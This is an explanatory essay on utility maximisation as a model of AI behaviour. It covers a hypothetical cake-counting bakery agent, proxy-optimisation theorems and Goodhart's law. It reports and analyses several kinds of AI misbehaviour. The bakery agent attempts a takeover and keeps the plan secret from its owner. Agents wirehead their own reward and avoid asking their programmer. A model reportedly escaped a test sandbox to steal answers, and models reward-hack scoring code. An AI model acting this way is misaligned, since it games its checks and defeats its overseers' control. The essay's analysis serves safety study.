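# Utility maximisation as a model of AI behaviour, and why narrow objectives produce unexpected strategies

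## Agents, world states and utility functions

Utility maximisation is a model of how an agent makes decisions. An agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. The model gives each possible result a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it. The agent then picks the action with the highest number on average, given what it expects each action to lead to. Economists developed the model to describe how people choose under uncertainty. Artificial intelligence (AI) textbooks adopted it to define rational behaviour for machines, and researchers who study the dangers of AI use it to explain how a system with a harmless-looking objective could act in ways nobody intended.

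In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their standard AI textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) use the word "agent" for anything that perceives an environment through sensors and acts on it. Examples include a person with eyes and hands, a robot with cameras and motors, and a program that reads and writes strings of bits. They even count a clock, as a degenerate case that perceives nothing. They mean the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a sharp division of the world into agents and everything else.

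A world state is a full description of how things are at one moment, including details the agent cannot see. Russell and Norvig give the example of a driver who has not checked the rear-view mirror. A car close behind and an empty road behind are different world states, but the view through the windscreen is the same in both. The driver has to act without knowing which state is the actual one, so the agent assigns probabilities to the possible current states and to the later states each action could lead to.

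A utility function is a rule that gives every world state a number, with higher numbers for states the agent prefers. For example, the rule could be to count the cakes on a shelf. A plain goal, such as reaching the airport, only sorts states into good and bad, and Russell and Norvig give two situations where that is too crude. A taxi that should be both fast and safe needs a rule for how much speed to give up for more safety. An agent with several goals, none of which it is certain to achieve, has to weigh each goal's importance against its chance of success.

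A utility function can also score a whole history instead of a single moment. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, defines utility over complete trajectories, from the first state to the last. A score for the final state alone leaves out how the agent got there, unless that state still holds some trace of it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls scoring rules "consequentialist" if they depend only on outcomes and never on the actions behind them.

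### The choice rule

If the agent knew exactly what each action would bring, it could simply compare the scores. Usually it doesn't know, so it averages. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the agent chooses the action for which this average is highest:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

Here $a$ is an action open to the agent and $s$ is a world state that might result. $P(s \mid a)$ is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong, of the probability that the world ends up in state $s$ if it takes action $a$. $U(s)$ is the utility of that state. Multiplying the two for every possible state and adding up the products, written $\sum_s$, gives the expected utility of $a$. $\arg\max_a$ picks the action with the largest sum, $a^*$, and an agent that always follows this rule is a maximiser. *Avoiding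 Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines a "utility agent" by the same formula, but writes $B$, for belief, instead of $P$.

Arbital's *Utility function*, an article in an online encyclopedia that covered AI safety, works through a case with ice cream. The agent's utility is 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate, and it has three options:

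| Option | What the agent may get | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% nothing, 50% chocolate | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| B | vanilla for certain | 1.0 × 5 = 5 |
| C | 30% nothing, 70% chocolate | 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 |

The agent takes C, and would take B if C were not on offer. The gamble is worth more than the sure thing when the chance of chocolate is above 62.5%. At 62.5%, both are worth 5.

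Doubling all three utilities, or adding 5 to each, would leave every choice the same. Only the relative gaps carry information: the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla. It follows that there is no sense in asking how much utility an agent has collected over its lifetime. Nor is utility some further substance that the agent hopes to get by way of ice cream. The agent pursues chocolate, and the number expresses how strongly. (The theory also has nothing to do with utilitarianism, a moral philosophy with a confusingly similar name.)

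Utility need not rise in proportion to money or quantity either. Most people would rather have a million dollars for certain than a coin flip for 2,000,010 dollars, although the coin flip pays five dollars more on average. Arbital represents this preference with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for the first million and 1.2 for the larger sum, which gives the sure million a utility of 1 and the coin flip an expected utility of 0.6. An agent whose utility is a count of items has no such diminishing returns, so the thousandth item adds as much utility as the first.

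Whether a choice is rational under this rule depends on what the agent could expect when choosing, not on what happens afterwards. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who sees a friend across an empty street and starts to cross, just as a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and lands on the spot. Crossing was still rational because the pedestrian had no reason to expect the accident.

### The agent's loop

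Choosing is one part of a cycle that the agent repeats. Russell and Norvig's running example is an automated taxi. Suppose it is driving to a station (the numbers in this example are invented).

The taxi first uses new data from its cameras and radio to update its estimate of the current world state, including parts it cannot see, such as the traffic beyond the next bend. Then it predicts which states might follow each action and how likely each one is. The motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, and the taxi estimates a 20% chance of a jam. The back road always takes 30 minutes. Next, the taxi calculates the expected utility of each route. If utility is minus the number of minutes the trip takes, the motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−60) = −28 and the back road's is −30, so the taxi turns onto the motorway. The world changes, new observations come in and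 the cycle starts again.

Gathering information is an action like any other, so the model needs no separate rule for it. The agent looks both ways before crossing a road whenever looking first has the higher expected utility.

An agent can do all this exactly only in small problems. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture, since the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially. Soares also allows for this limit in his slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*. His example agent, an enchanted broom, calculates an expected utility for each action and then performs a "sorta-argmax", meaning it picks roughly the best action it can find.

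### What "fixed" means

Suppose a traffic report raises the chance of a jam to 50%. The motorway's expected utility falls to −40, so the taxi takes the back road, even though its utility function is unchanged and each minute still lowers the score by one point. In the plain model, what the agent learns can change $P$ but not $U$. If the taxi learned that its passenger gets carsick on back roads, this would not affect the score unless the utility function already had a term for carsickness.

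A harder case is an agent that can rewrite its own utility function. It would have to judge the rewrite with its current function, and by that standard a different function will normally lead to worse results. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that one formal class of agents will not choose to make the change. But Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that this result holds only when the agent foresees how the change will affect its later behaviour and scores that behaviour by its present utility function. Designers who neglect either condition may get an agent that swaps its goal for an easier one.

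Some designs deliberately drop this assumption. Unlike a plain maximiser, a value learning agent, as Everitt and Hutter describe it, starts out unsure which utility function is the true one. It treats its observations as evidence on the question, so learning changes the scores.

### Utility, reward and proxy

Reward is the signal that developers use to adjust a system while they train it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes this training as a search for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Utility, by contrast, is what the agent's own choices aim at. Levine notes that a trained system often does not pursue the reward used to train it, especially in conditions unlike those of its training.

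Everitt and Hutter use a chess player to show how an agent that values states of the world can differ from one that values reward. Winning earns 1 and losing earns −1. If those numbers are utilities of positions on the board, the agent tries to win at chess. If the agent instead aims to maximise the incoming reward signal, and is sufficiently intelligent, it will tamper with its sensor to make it always read 1, which is known as wireheading. Much of the writing on AI risk is about the first kind of agent. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* specifies in a footnote that it is about utility functions that "encode value for states of affairs" and sets aside reward-seeking learners.

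A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and it can serve as a reward or a utility function. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, designers need one because their real preferences are too complex to write down exactly; they may, for instance, infer an approximation from a person's choices between pairs of recorded runs. In a 1995 example from Russell and Norvig, a cleaning agent is judged by the amount of dirt it picks up, so a clever one will carry in a load of dirt every morning and clean it up again. The owner wanted a clean floor, but the amount of dirt collected is easier to measure.

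### A design and a description

The model has two uses, which are easy to confuse. An engineer can use it as a design for a program that contains a utility function, computes expected utilities and outputs the best action it finds, much as game-playing programs compare the positions that different moves lead to.

An observer can also use a utility function to describe an agent's behaviour without claiming that the agent contains one. Russell and Norvig write that any rational agent "can be described as possessing a utility function", and they treat having an explicit one as a separate matter. For example, a calculator that finds square roots can be described as doing well at accuracy, though its program need not represent accuracy as a standard. Such descriptions are useful for prediction. The AI Safety Book's *Utility Functions* describes calculating which actions would maximise an agent's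 utility and expecting the agent to take them.

A utility function describes an agent's choices better than its internal workings. In the ice-cream example, a utility of 8.1 for chocolate would produce the same three-way ranking as 8, and the agent may contain neither number. Its beliefs are also uncertain, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. Someone who carries an umbrella on a bright morning may expect rain, or may think it only possible and hate getting wet.

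The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents expected utility theory as an account of how people should decide, whereas classical economics often uses it to describe how they do.

### Where the model comes from

In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utilities instead of sums of money. The idea's modern form dates from 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. AI inherited the idea from economics, and students still learn it. In *Rational Decisions*, lecture slides for an AI course at Berkeley, Russell and Song teach it as the principle of maximum expected utility, then ask, among other questions, where utilities come from and how we know that averaging them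 makes sense.

Marcus Hutter proposed the most general version in 2000, a theoretical agent called AIXI that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. It adjusts the weights as observations arrive and plans for the highest total reward across the whole mixture. No other agent has a higher expected total reward under that weighting. No computer can run AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, uses it as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. The report compares AIXI to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to show how to build an engine.

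Strictly speaking, AIXI maximises a reward it receives from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend it to a wide class of utility functions over histories. They do so partly because letting users specify the utility function might help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

People who study AI risk adopted the model largely because it requires few details about the machine. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk to AI researchers, Omohundro (2009) said he didn't care whether they built their systems from neural networks or theorem provers. He argued that almost any sufficiently powerful system would come to behave like the rational agent of economics, because inconsistent preferences waste resources and a system that can improve itself has reason to remove the inconsistencies.

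With this model, a researcher can write an objective in one line, assume any level of ability, and work out what the agent would do. In *AI Alignment*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky does this for a broom with the task of filling a cauldron. Its utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Soares compares the broom's utility function with a human's, which has the same 1 and 0 but also −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone dies, "and a whole lot more".

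## What an agent that counts cakes does in a bakery

Suppose the owner of a small-town bakery hands the business to an agent that follows the choice rule exactly. The owner wants the shop to do well, and a shop that does well makes plenty of cakes, so the owner sets the agent's utility equal to the number of cakes that exist. The agent thinks of six plans. Each plan either works and yields the number of cakes shown, or fails and yields none. (The bakery and its figures are an invented illustration.)

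| Plan | Chance of success | Cakes if it works | Expected cakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baking | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| Ordinary baking with spare ovens | 99.9% | 100 | 99.9 |
| Overnight baking without safety checks | 95% | 150 | 142.5 |
| Buying the town's flour on credit | 90% | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Thimble-sized cakes | 99% | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Trying to take control of every bakery in the country | 2% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

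The agent tries to take control of every bakery in the country, because 20,000 is the largest number in the last column. It estimates that the attempt has a 2% chance of producing a million cakes and a 98% chance of failing and leaving it with none. The 20,000 is the average over many such attempts. If a hundred countries each had one such agent, about two of the agents would succeed, and their two million cakes would average 20,000 per attempt.

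The takeover would still beat thimble-sized cakes if its chance of success were only 1%, half of what the agent estimates. A chance of one in ten thousand would be enough to beat ordinary baking, with or without spare ovens.

### No number of cakes is enough

The agent accepts such poor odds because a count has no diminishing returns. To the agent, a million cakes are worth exactly ten thousand times as much as a hundred. The owner's returns do diminish, because the first hundred cakes fill the day's orders, the next hundred go stale, and most of a million would have to be thrown away. Even if the owner valued a million cakes at 40 times as much as a hundred, the takeover would be worth 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 of a full day's baking, while ordinary baking is worth 0.99, so the owner would stick to baking. The two options would be equally good only if the owner valued the million at 49.5 times as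 much.

An objective is unbounded if its score can always go higher, as a count of cakes can. An agent that already had its million cakes would have as much reason to make another as it had to make the first. Because the count has no limit, a large enough payoff can also make up for very low odds. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion cakes has an expected value of a million cakes, fifty times that of the takeover, so the agent would switch to such a plan if it found one. A cap on the count would rule out that kind of gamble, though it brings other problems.

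When the prize is large, a small error in the agent's estimate of its chances can also lead it to choose the wrong plan. The 2% is only an estimate, and each percentage point adds 10,000 expected cakes, more than the whole thimble plan is worth. If the true chance were one in a thousand, the takeover would be worth 1,000 expected cakes, about a tenth as many as the thimble plan. An agent that put the chance at 2% would attempt the takeover anyway, which would be a bad decision even if only cakes mattered.

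### What the count leaves out

Overnight baking without safety checks has a 5% chance of failure, and failure could mean a fire. The agent counts a fire only as the loss of 150 cakes, so the expected utility is 142.5 whether a failure just ruins the cakes or also burns down the house next door.

Buying the town's flour on credit leaves the owner with a debt, 5,000 cakes that a small town cannot eat, and angry competitors who have no flour. None of this affects the agent's choice, because the utility function has no term for it. In the words of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), a utility function such as the total number of paperclips "fully specifies the agent's concerns". The agent is not hostile to the neighbours, and would make them rich if that led to one more cake. The spare ovens add 0.9 of an expected cake, so if the only alternative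 is ordinary baking, the agent buys them whatever they cost the owner.

For this agent, a cake is anything the owner's counter accepts, and the counter has no minimum size and no test for taste. The agent therefore hasn't misunderstood the word when it makes thimble-sized cakes. A counting rule also needs an input. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) tries to design such a rule for paperclips and finds essentially two candidates for the input, the agent's observations and its model of the world. If the bakery's counter uses a camera above the shelf, a cake is whatever registers as one on camera, and if it uses the agent's model of the world, a cake is whatever the model classes as one. Customers' opinions don't affect the count in either case.

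The owner could forbid all these plans, of course, provided the owner thought of them first.

### A weaker agent looks well behaved

If an agent has the same utility function but can think of only the first two plans, it buys the spare ovens. This looks conscientious to the owner, because the agent guards against breakdowns and the customers get their cakes 999 days out of 1,000.

The table lists the plans from lowest expected value to highest, so each plan added to the agent's repertoire changes what it does, even though its utility function stays the same. An agent that knows three plans drops the safety checks. With four it buys up the flour, with five it shrinks the cakes, and with all six it targets the other bakeries.

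The owner could have watched the weak agent for a year without seeing the danger. Its good service was consistent with either utility function, since an agent that valued happy customers would also have bought the spare ovens. Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* describes the same problem from the designer's side. A designer picks a goal because the best way they can think of to achieve it would be beneficial. The AI then finds a higher-scoring option that the designer never imagined. In Yudkowsky's example, someone tells an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy, but it can produce far more smiles by converting all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces.

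An agent may also know about the takeover but not attempt it because it rates its chances of success too low. At a 0.5% chance, the takeover is worth 5,000 expected cakes, so the agent makes thimble-sized cakes instead. The two plans have equal expected value at 0.99%. If the agent got slightly better at negotiating and its chances rose from 0.9% to 1.1%, it would switch directly from making tiny cakes to trying to take over an industry.

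### Midas, the broom and the paperclips

Stories about wishes that come true too literally are much older than computers. King Midas asks the god Dionysus to let everything he touches turn to gold, and his food and drink harden in his hands. In Ovid's version he washes the gift off in a river, while in the version Aristotle knew he starves. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, treats Midas, the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice as one old story: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, read Midas as a story about language as well as greed. The gods gave him what he asked for, but he couldn't state in advance every restriction his wish needed.

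The closest precedent for the bakery is an imagined bottle factory in Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). The factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and it bankrupts its owner with a vast stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was particularly worried about speed. If a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in, its owner has to be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one he really wants, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The bakery owner has the same problem if the agent buys the town's flour before he notices anything wrong.

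Soares's enchanted broom floods the workshop for a slightly different reason. Its score stops at 1 once the cauldron is full, so it gains nothing by overfilling it. But the cauldron might leak, and another bucket always makes it a little more certain that the cauldron is full, so the broom keeps fetching water. The broom is repeating, without end, a step like the one from ordinary baking to spare ovens.

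The paperclip example comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first uses it to argue that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagines a well-meaning team of programmers who give a superintelligence this goal by mistake. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

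The paperclip example has changed a little since Bostrom's version. Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes an AI that values something people would consider almost worthless, such as paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles, and that could destroy humanity even if its designers were competent and meant no harm. The bakery is closer to Bostrom's version. Its owner does want cakes, but only up to a limit, and the mistake was to leave that limit out of the agent's objective.

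### Would a clever agent know better?

The wish-granter in most of these stories seems obtuse, so a reader might object that an agent clever enough to take over an industry could surely work out that the owner never wanted that.

The agent could understand what the owner wants, and might even know it in more detail than the owner does. But like the taxi's traffic report, this knowledge changes only the agent's probabilities, so a million cakes still score a million. If the agent foresees that the takeover would horrify the owner, it learns that the owner may try to stop it, which is a reason to keep the plan secret.

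The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives this reply under the heading *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?* It describes a "cube maximizer", an AI whose only objective is to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. According to the reply, this AI can understand happiness perfectly well, although many people feel that it must be missing something and would choose happiness if it really knew what happiness was like. The AI correctly concludes that happiness is not a cube and that rewriting itself to pursue happiness would not lead to more cubes, so it doesn't do so. The reply compares it to a skilled driver who doesn't want to go anywhere you want to go, and whose destination wouldn't change with driving lessons.

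A footnote addresses the objection that a single objective is too crude. The AI could have many complicated preferences, with a few stars' worth of energy enough to satisfy most of them. If it prefers to use the rest for cubes, the argument still holds, largely unchanged.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* examines cases where an agent has reason to change its goal. In one, the agent gives up almost its entire original utility function for one suited to survival, largely because its goals affect how other agents treat it. This agent is an exception to the pattern of the cube maximiser, which keeps its goal, but it changes because the other agents are powerful. A bakery agent with nobody to fear would have no such reason to adopt the owner's wishes.

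A better form of the objection leaves the table alone and denies that anyone needs to build an agent like this. Why use a cake count at all, if a machine can understand the request behind it? Bostrom had already suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to help work out what they really intended by a request, so that clumsy wording would do less damage. (He added that this made the choice of its top-level goal no less important, since the machine has to want to help.)

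*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 essay, argues that language models had by then made much of this practical. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said, and it could tell good outcomes from bad ones roughly as well as an ordinary person. The essay criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. On its reading, the institute's researchers expected two separate difficulties: writing down a function that captures what people value, and getting an AI to pursue that function. Soares called the flooding broom "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, but the essay predicted that AI systems of the near future would not fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

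In the bakery, this would mean replacing the cake count with a language model's judgement. The agent would describe each plan to the model, ask how good the result would be from the owner's point of view, and use the answer as its score. Thimble-sized cakes and the takeover would both score poorly. The essay argues only that GPT-4's judgements can be inspected and could serve as the function that an agent maximises, not that GPT-4 cares about human values. Getting an agent to pursue that function is still a separate task.

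Carlsmith takes up that second task in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Developers first train today's AI systems on a vast amount of human writing, so the systems need concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. Carlsmith grants that a system can know what these words mean without being motivated by them, but he argues that having the concepts so early makes them more likely to shape its motives. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not have pointed human motives at "inclusive genetic fitness" because until recently no human had the concept. He also notes that fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. Still, he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange if anyone really understood them.

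Building an agent to find out what people mean is also harder than it sounds. In *Cake, or death!*, an agent thinks its true utility is equally likely to be one point per cake or one point per death. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which utility is right without losing any points. If it doesn't ask, it causes the deaths, because their expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the cake. If it asks, it will do as the programmer answers, but it still scores both outcomes by its current half-and-half values. Asking is therefore worth the average of 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1, so the agent prefers not to ask.

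One repair is to score each outcome by whichever utility function would turn out to be correct. Asking is then worth (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, so the agent asks. But if it can guess that the programmer will answer "cake", asking is worth only 1 and it goes back to not asking. The post solves this by also requiring that the agent's actions never shift its beliefs about the correct utility function in a direction it can predict. A sequel, *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, lets the agent choose whom to ask. A hundred people called Harry would answer "cake", and one called Gertrude would answer "death". Deaths are easier to produce than cakes, so an agent that can settle its values by asking any of these people has a reason to look for Gertrude.

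Present systems have a mixed record of acting on what people mean. In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan describe a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could hack, with its safety filters off and no intended access to the internet. Without being told to, the model broke out and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Schneier and Raghavan propose a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between the words of a request and what the person meant, and they expect AI systems to get better at closing that gap.

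*AIs as Modern Genies* says such failures happen because AI does not yet understand the caveats that people leave unspoken. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points to a different cause. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, caught models getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in its scoring code or subverting the task. The models showed that they knew users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. METR concluded that the models understood users well enough but seemed not to share their goals. This is much closer to the cake counter than to an obtuse genie, although a model that gives the right answer when asked may not have used that knowledge while it worked.

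## Why whatever the objective leaves out is sacrificed

The bakery agent's objective counts cakes and has no term for clean air, so neither dirtying the air nor keeping it clean directly changes the agent's score. But cakes and clean air compete for the same resources. Ovens burn fuel, which dirties the air, and money spent on chimney filters can't be spent on flour. An agent that scores only cakes can therefore nearly always raise its score a little by polluting more.

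### Cakes and clean air

Suppose a town has ten units of resources to divide between cakes, $c$, and clean air, $a$, so that $c + a = 10$. (The town, like the bakery, is an invented illustration.) Its true welfare is

$$W = \ln c + \ln a$$

The logarithms give both goods diminishing returns, since doubling either one always adds the same amount of welfare. The agent's objective counts only $c$. The agent starts with one unit of resources in cakes and moves more into cakes a little at a time.

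| Cakes, c | Clean air, a | Welfare, W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Up to $c = 5$, the agent's score and the town's welfare rise together, so anyone who checked on the agent at 2, 3 and 4 would have found it doing an excellent job. After that, each step raises the score but lowers welfare, which is back to its starting level by $c = 9$.

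The agent keeps replacing clean air with cake past the halfway point because doing so still raises its score. Adding cake raises welfare at a rate of $1/c$, while losing the air it replaces lowers welfare at a rate of $1/a$. These rates are 1 and 0.11 at the start, but 0.1 and 10 at $c = 9.9$. Between $c = 9.9$ and $c = 9.99$, the agent gains 0.09 units of cake while the town loses 2.3 points of welfare, more than twice what it gained as $c$ rose from 1 to 5. As the agent approaches ten units of cake and no clean air, welfare falls without limit.

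### The general theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that whatever the objective leaves out is sacrificed in a wide class of cases. In their model, a world state is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person's true utility goes up whenever any attribute does. The agent gets a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes. Every attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources and has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The agent moves the world through the states its resources allow until the proxy is as high as possible.

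If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor. Suppose clean air is missing from the proxy and is still above its floor. The agent could then reduce it slightly without lowering the proxy, and use the freed resources to make more cakes, which would raise the proxy. So the state was not the agent's best one. This holds however little clean air remains and however few extra cakes the agent could make by reducing it.

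An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the person ends up badly off. For any level of true utility, however low, pursuing the proxy eventually pushes true utility to that level or below if the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. This requires the states that are both feasible and at least that good to form a compact set, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads somewhere impossible or somewhere bad. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns like those in the town meet this condition. The condition is also necessary, because without it an agent could push some proxy to its limit while true utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

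Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's worked example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The researchers tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility ended below its starting level each time.

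The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every attribute uses resources, so that giving up some of one always allows more of another. In the real world, however, one attribute often depends on another. If bakers fall ill when the air is bad, an agent that maximises cakes will keep the air clean enough for its bakers, but only until it finds a way to bake without them.

A high floor can also rescue the town. If the wind always keeps at least two units of clean air there, the agent stops at $c = 8$ with welfare of 2.77, and the town is better off than it was at the start. The philosopher Sven Neth raises this as an objection in *Against Proxy Optimization*, because the theorem shows only that optimisation would be harmful if the floors were low. He also objects that the compactness condition is too demanding, since it excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can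 get. A proxy can obviously fail in a world with such a limit.

Neth replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it falls to that minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, an agent that settles on the state with the highest proxy score must make things worse than they are today. The town meets the condition if its air can run out, but not if the wind guarantees two units. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. It can gain by letting the significance of each paper slip a little, but if significance falls to the minimum, no number of papers makes up for it. Neither theorem shows how soon the decline begins.

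Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two repairs. The first is to build an agent that raises the proxy only in ways that leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. The second is to have a person keep revising the proxy so that it covers whatever would add the most value per unit of resources at the time. In the town, that would mean asking for cakes until $c$ gets close to 5 and then stopping. The second repair works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to revise the proxy in time. Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, and both repairs need those measurements.

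### Options the designer never considered

The town's designer could have drawn a graph of welfare against cakes and seen the peak. The designer of a real objective usually has no such graph, only a handful of options that someone has thought about. An "unforeseen maximum", which Yudkowsky illustrated with molecular smiley faces, arises because the agent searches a larger set of options than the designer did. A designer who had pictured only one to five units of cakes would be right that more cakes always meant more welfare within that range.

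Yudkowsky's real-life example is a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data from its senses. Discovering a law of nature lets you describe many observations with one short rule, so Schmidhuber expected such an AI to do science, and to make art for similar reasons. In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could instead build a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. Each stream would look like incompressible noise until the AI learned the key, and could then be compressed to almost nothing. This would produce far larger gains in compression than physics does, without the AI doing any science or making any art.

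More careful checking may not help much. Yudkowsky suspects that people looking for options mostly think of normal and worthwhile ones, so they are likely to miss an option that is strange and worthless. The options that best meet a machine's objective may well be strange. Neth quotes Russell's remark that a system whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

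### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control. The usual version today is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, follows Manheim and Garrabrant in listing at least four ways this can happen, two of which matter here.

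In regressional Goodhart, the proxy is merely a noisy measure of the goal. Suppose a basketball coach picks players by a score that is skill plus luck, both normally distributed and equally variable. A player who scores four points above average is then, on average, only two points above average in skill. Being choosier still brings in better players on average. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to deal with, because a coach who knows how noisy the scores are can discount them.

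In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over a familiar range but fails outside it. In the town example, data from $c = 1$ to $c = 5$ would show cakes and welfare always rising together, so a discount based on that data would not correct for what happens at $c = 9$. *Embedded Agency* notes that this change is difficult to anticipate because it comes only when a system optimises harder than before.

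The harm done by errors in a measure depends largely on how often they are very large. Suppose the cake counter is usually right to within a cake or two, but for one plan in ten thousand a fault makes it read a million. An agent that compares ten plans will almost certainly not encounter the fault. An agent that compares a million plans will encounter it about a hundred times, and those hundred plans will top its list whether or not they are any good. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), study a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, then among the top-scoring options a higher score goes with a worse result. Majka and El-Mhamdi, in *The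 Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and find that the relationship between the two also matters.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to general-purpose AI. They begin with an assumption they think many researchers make without noticing, that training produces a model which actually satisfies its objective. In practice it never quite does, because models have limited capacity, training data are finite and the search for the best settings stops early. The objective, in turn, never fully captures what the developers intended. So there is always a gap between the goal and what training selects for, and further optimisation can do one of three things:

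- **Benign:** it still brings the developers more of what they want.
- **Weak:** it becomes useless, because higher scores no longer indicate anything about the goal.
- **Strong:** it does active harm, in some cases without limit.

Which of these applies depends mainly on whether extreme values are more common in the gap or in the goal. Nobody can write down the goal, so developers can't check which case they are in or find the point where optimisation turns harmful before they reach it. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit how hard they optimise such systems, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

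The argument for caution is stronger than their claim that the strong case is a plausible default. As they acknowledge, the theorems cover particular families of distributions. They expect large gaps because an AI serving complex human preferences can go wrong in many directions that its objective doesn't constrain. This is reasonable, but nobody can show that the gap's extremes are the larger ones without a way to measure the gap. Their limit is attractive because we don't have the formula for welfare, but that also makes the limit hard to set. Only someone with the formula could know that the town should stop at $c = 5$.

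There is some evidence from real training that proxies fail in this way. Neth points to a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained systems against a simplified model of reward. Much as in the town example, true performance rose and then fell while the proxy kept going up.

### How small an error is enough?

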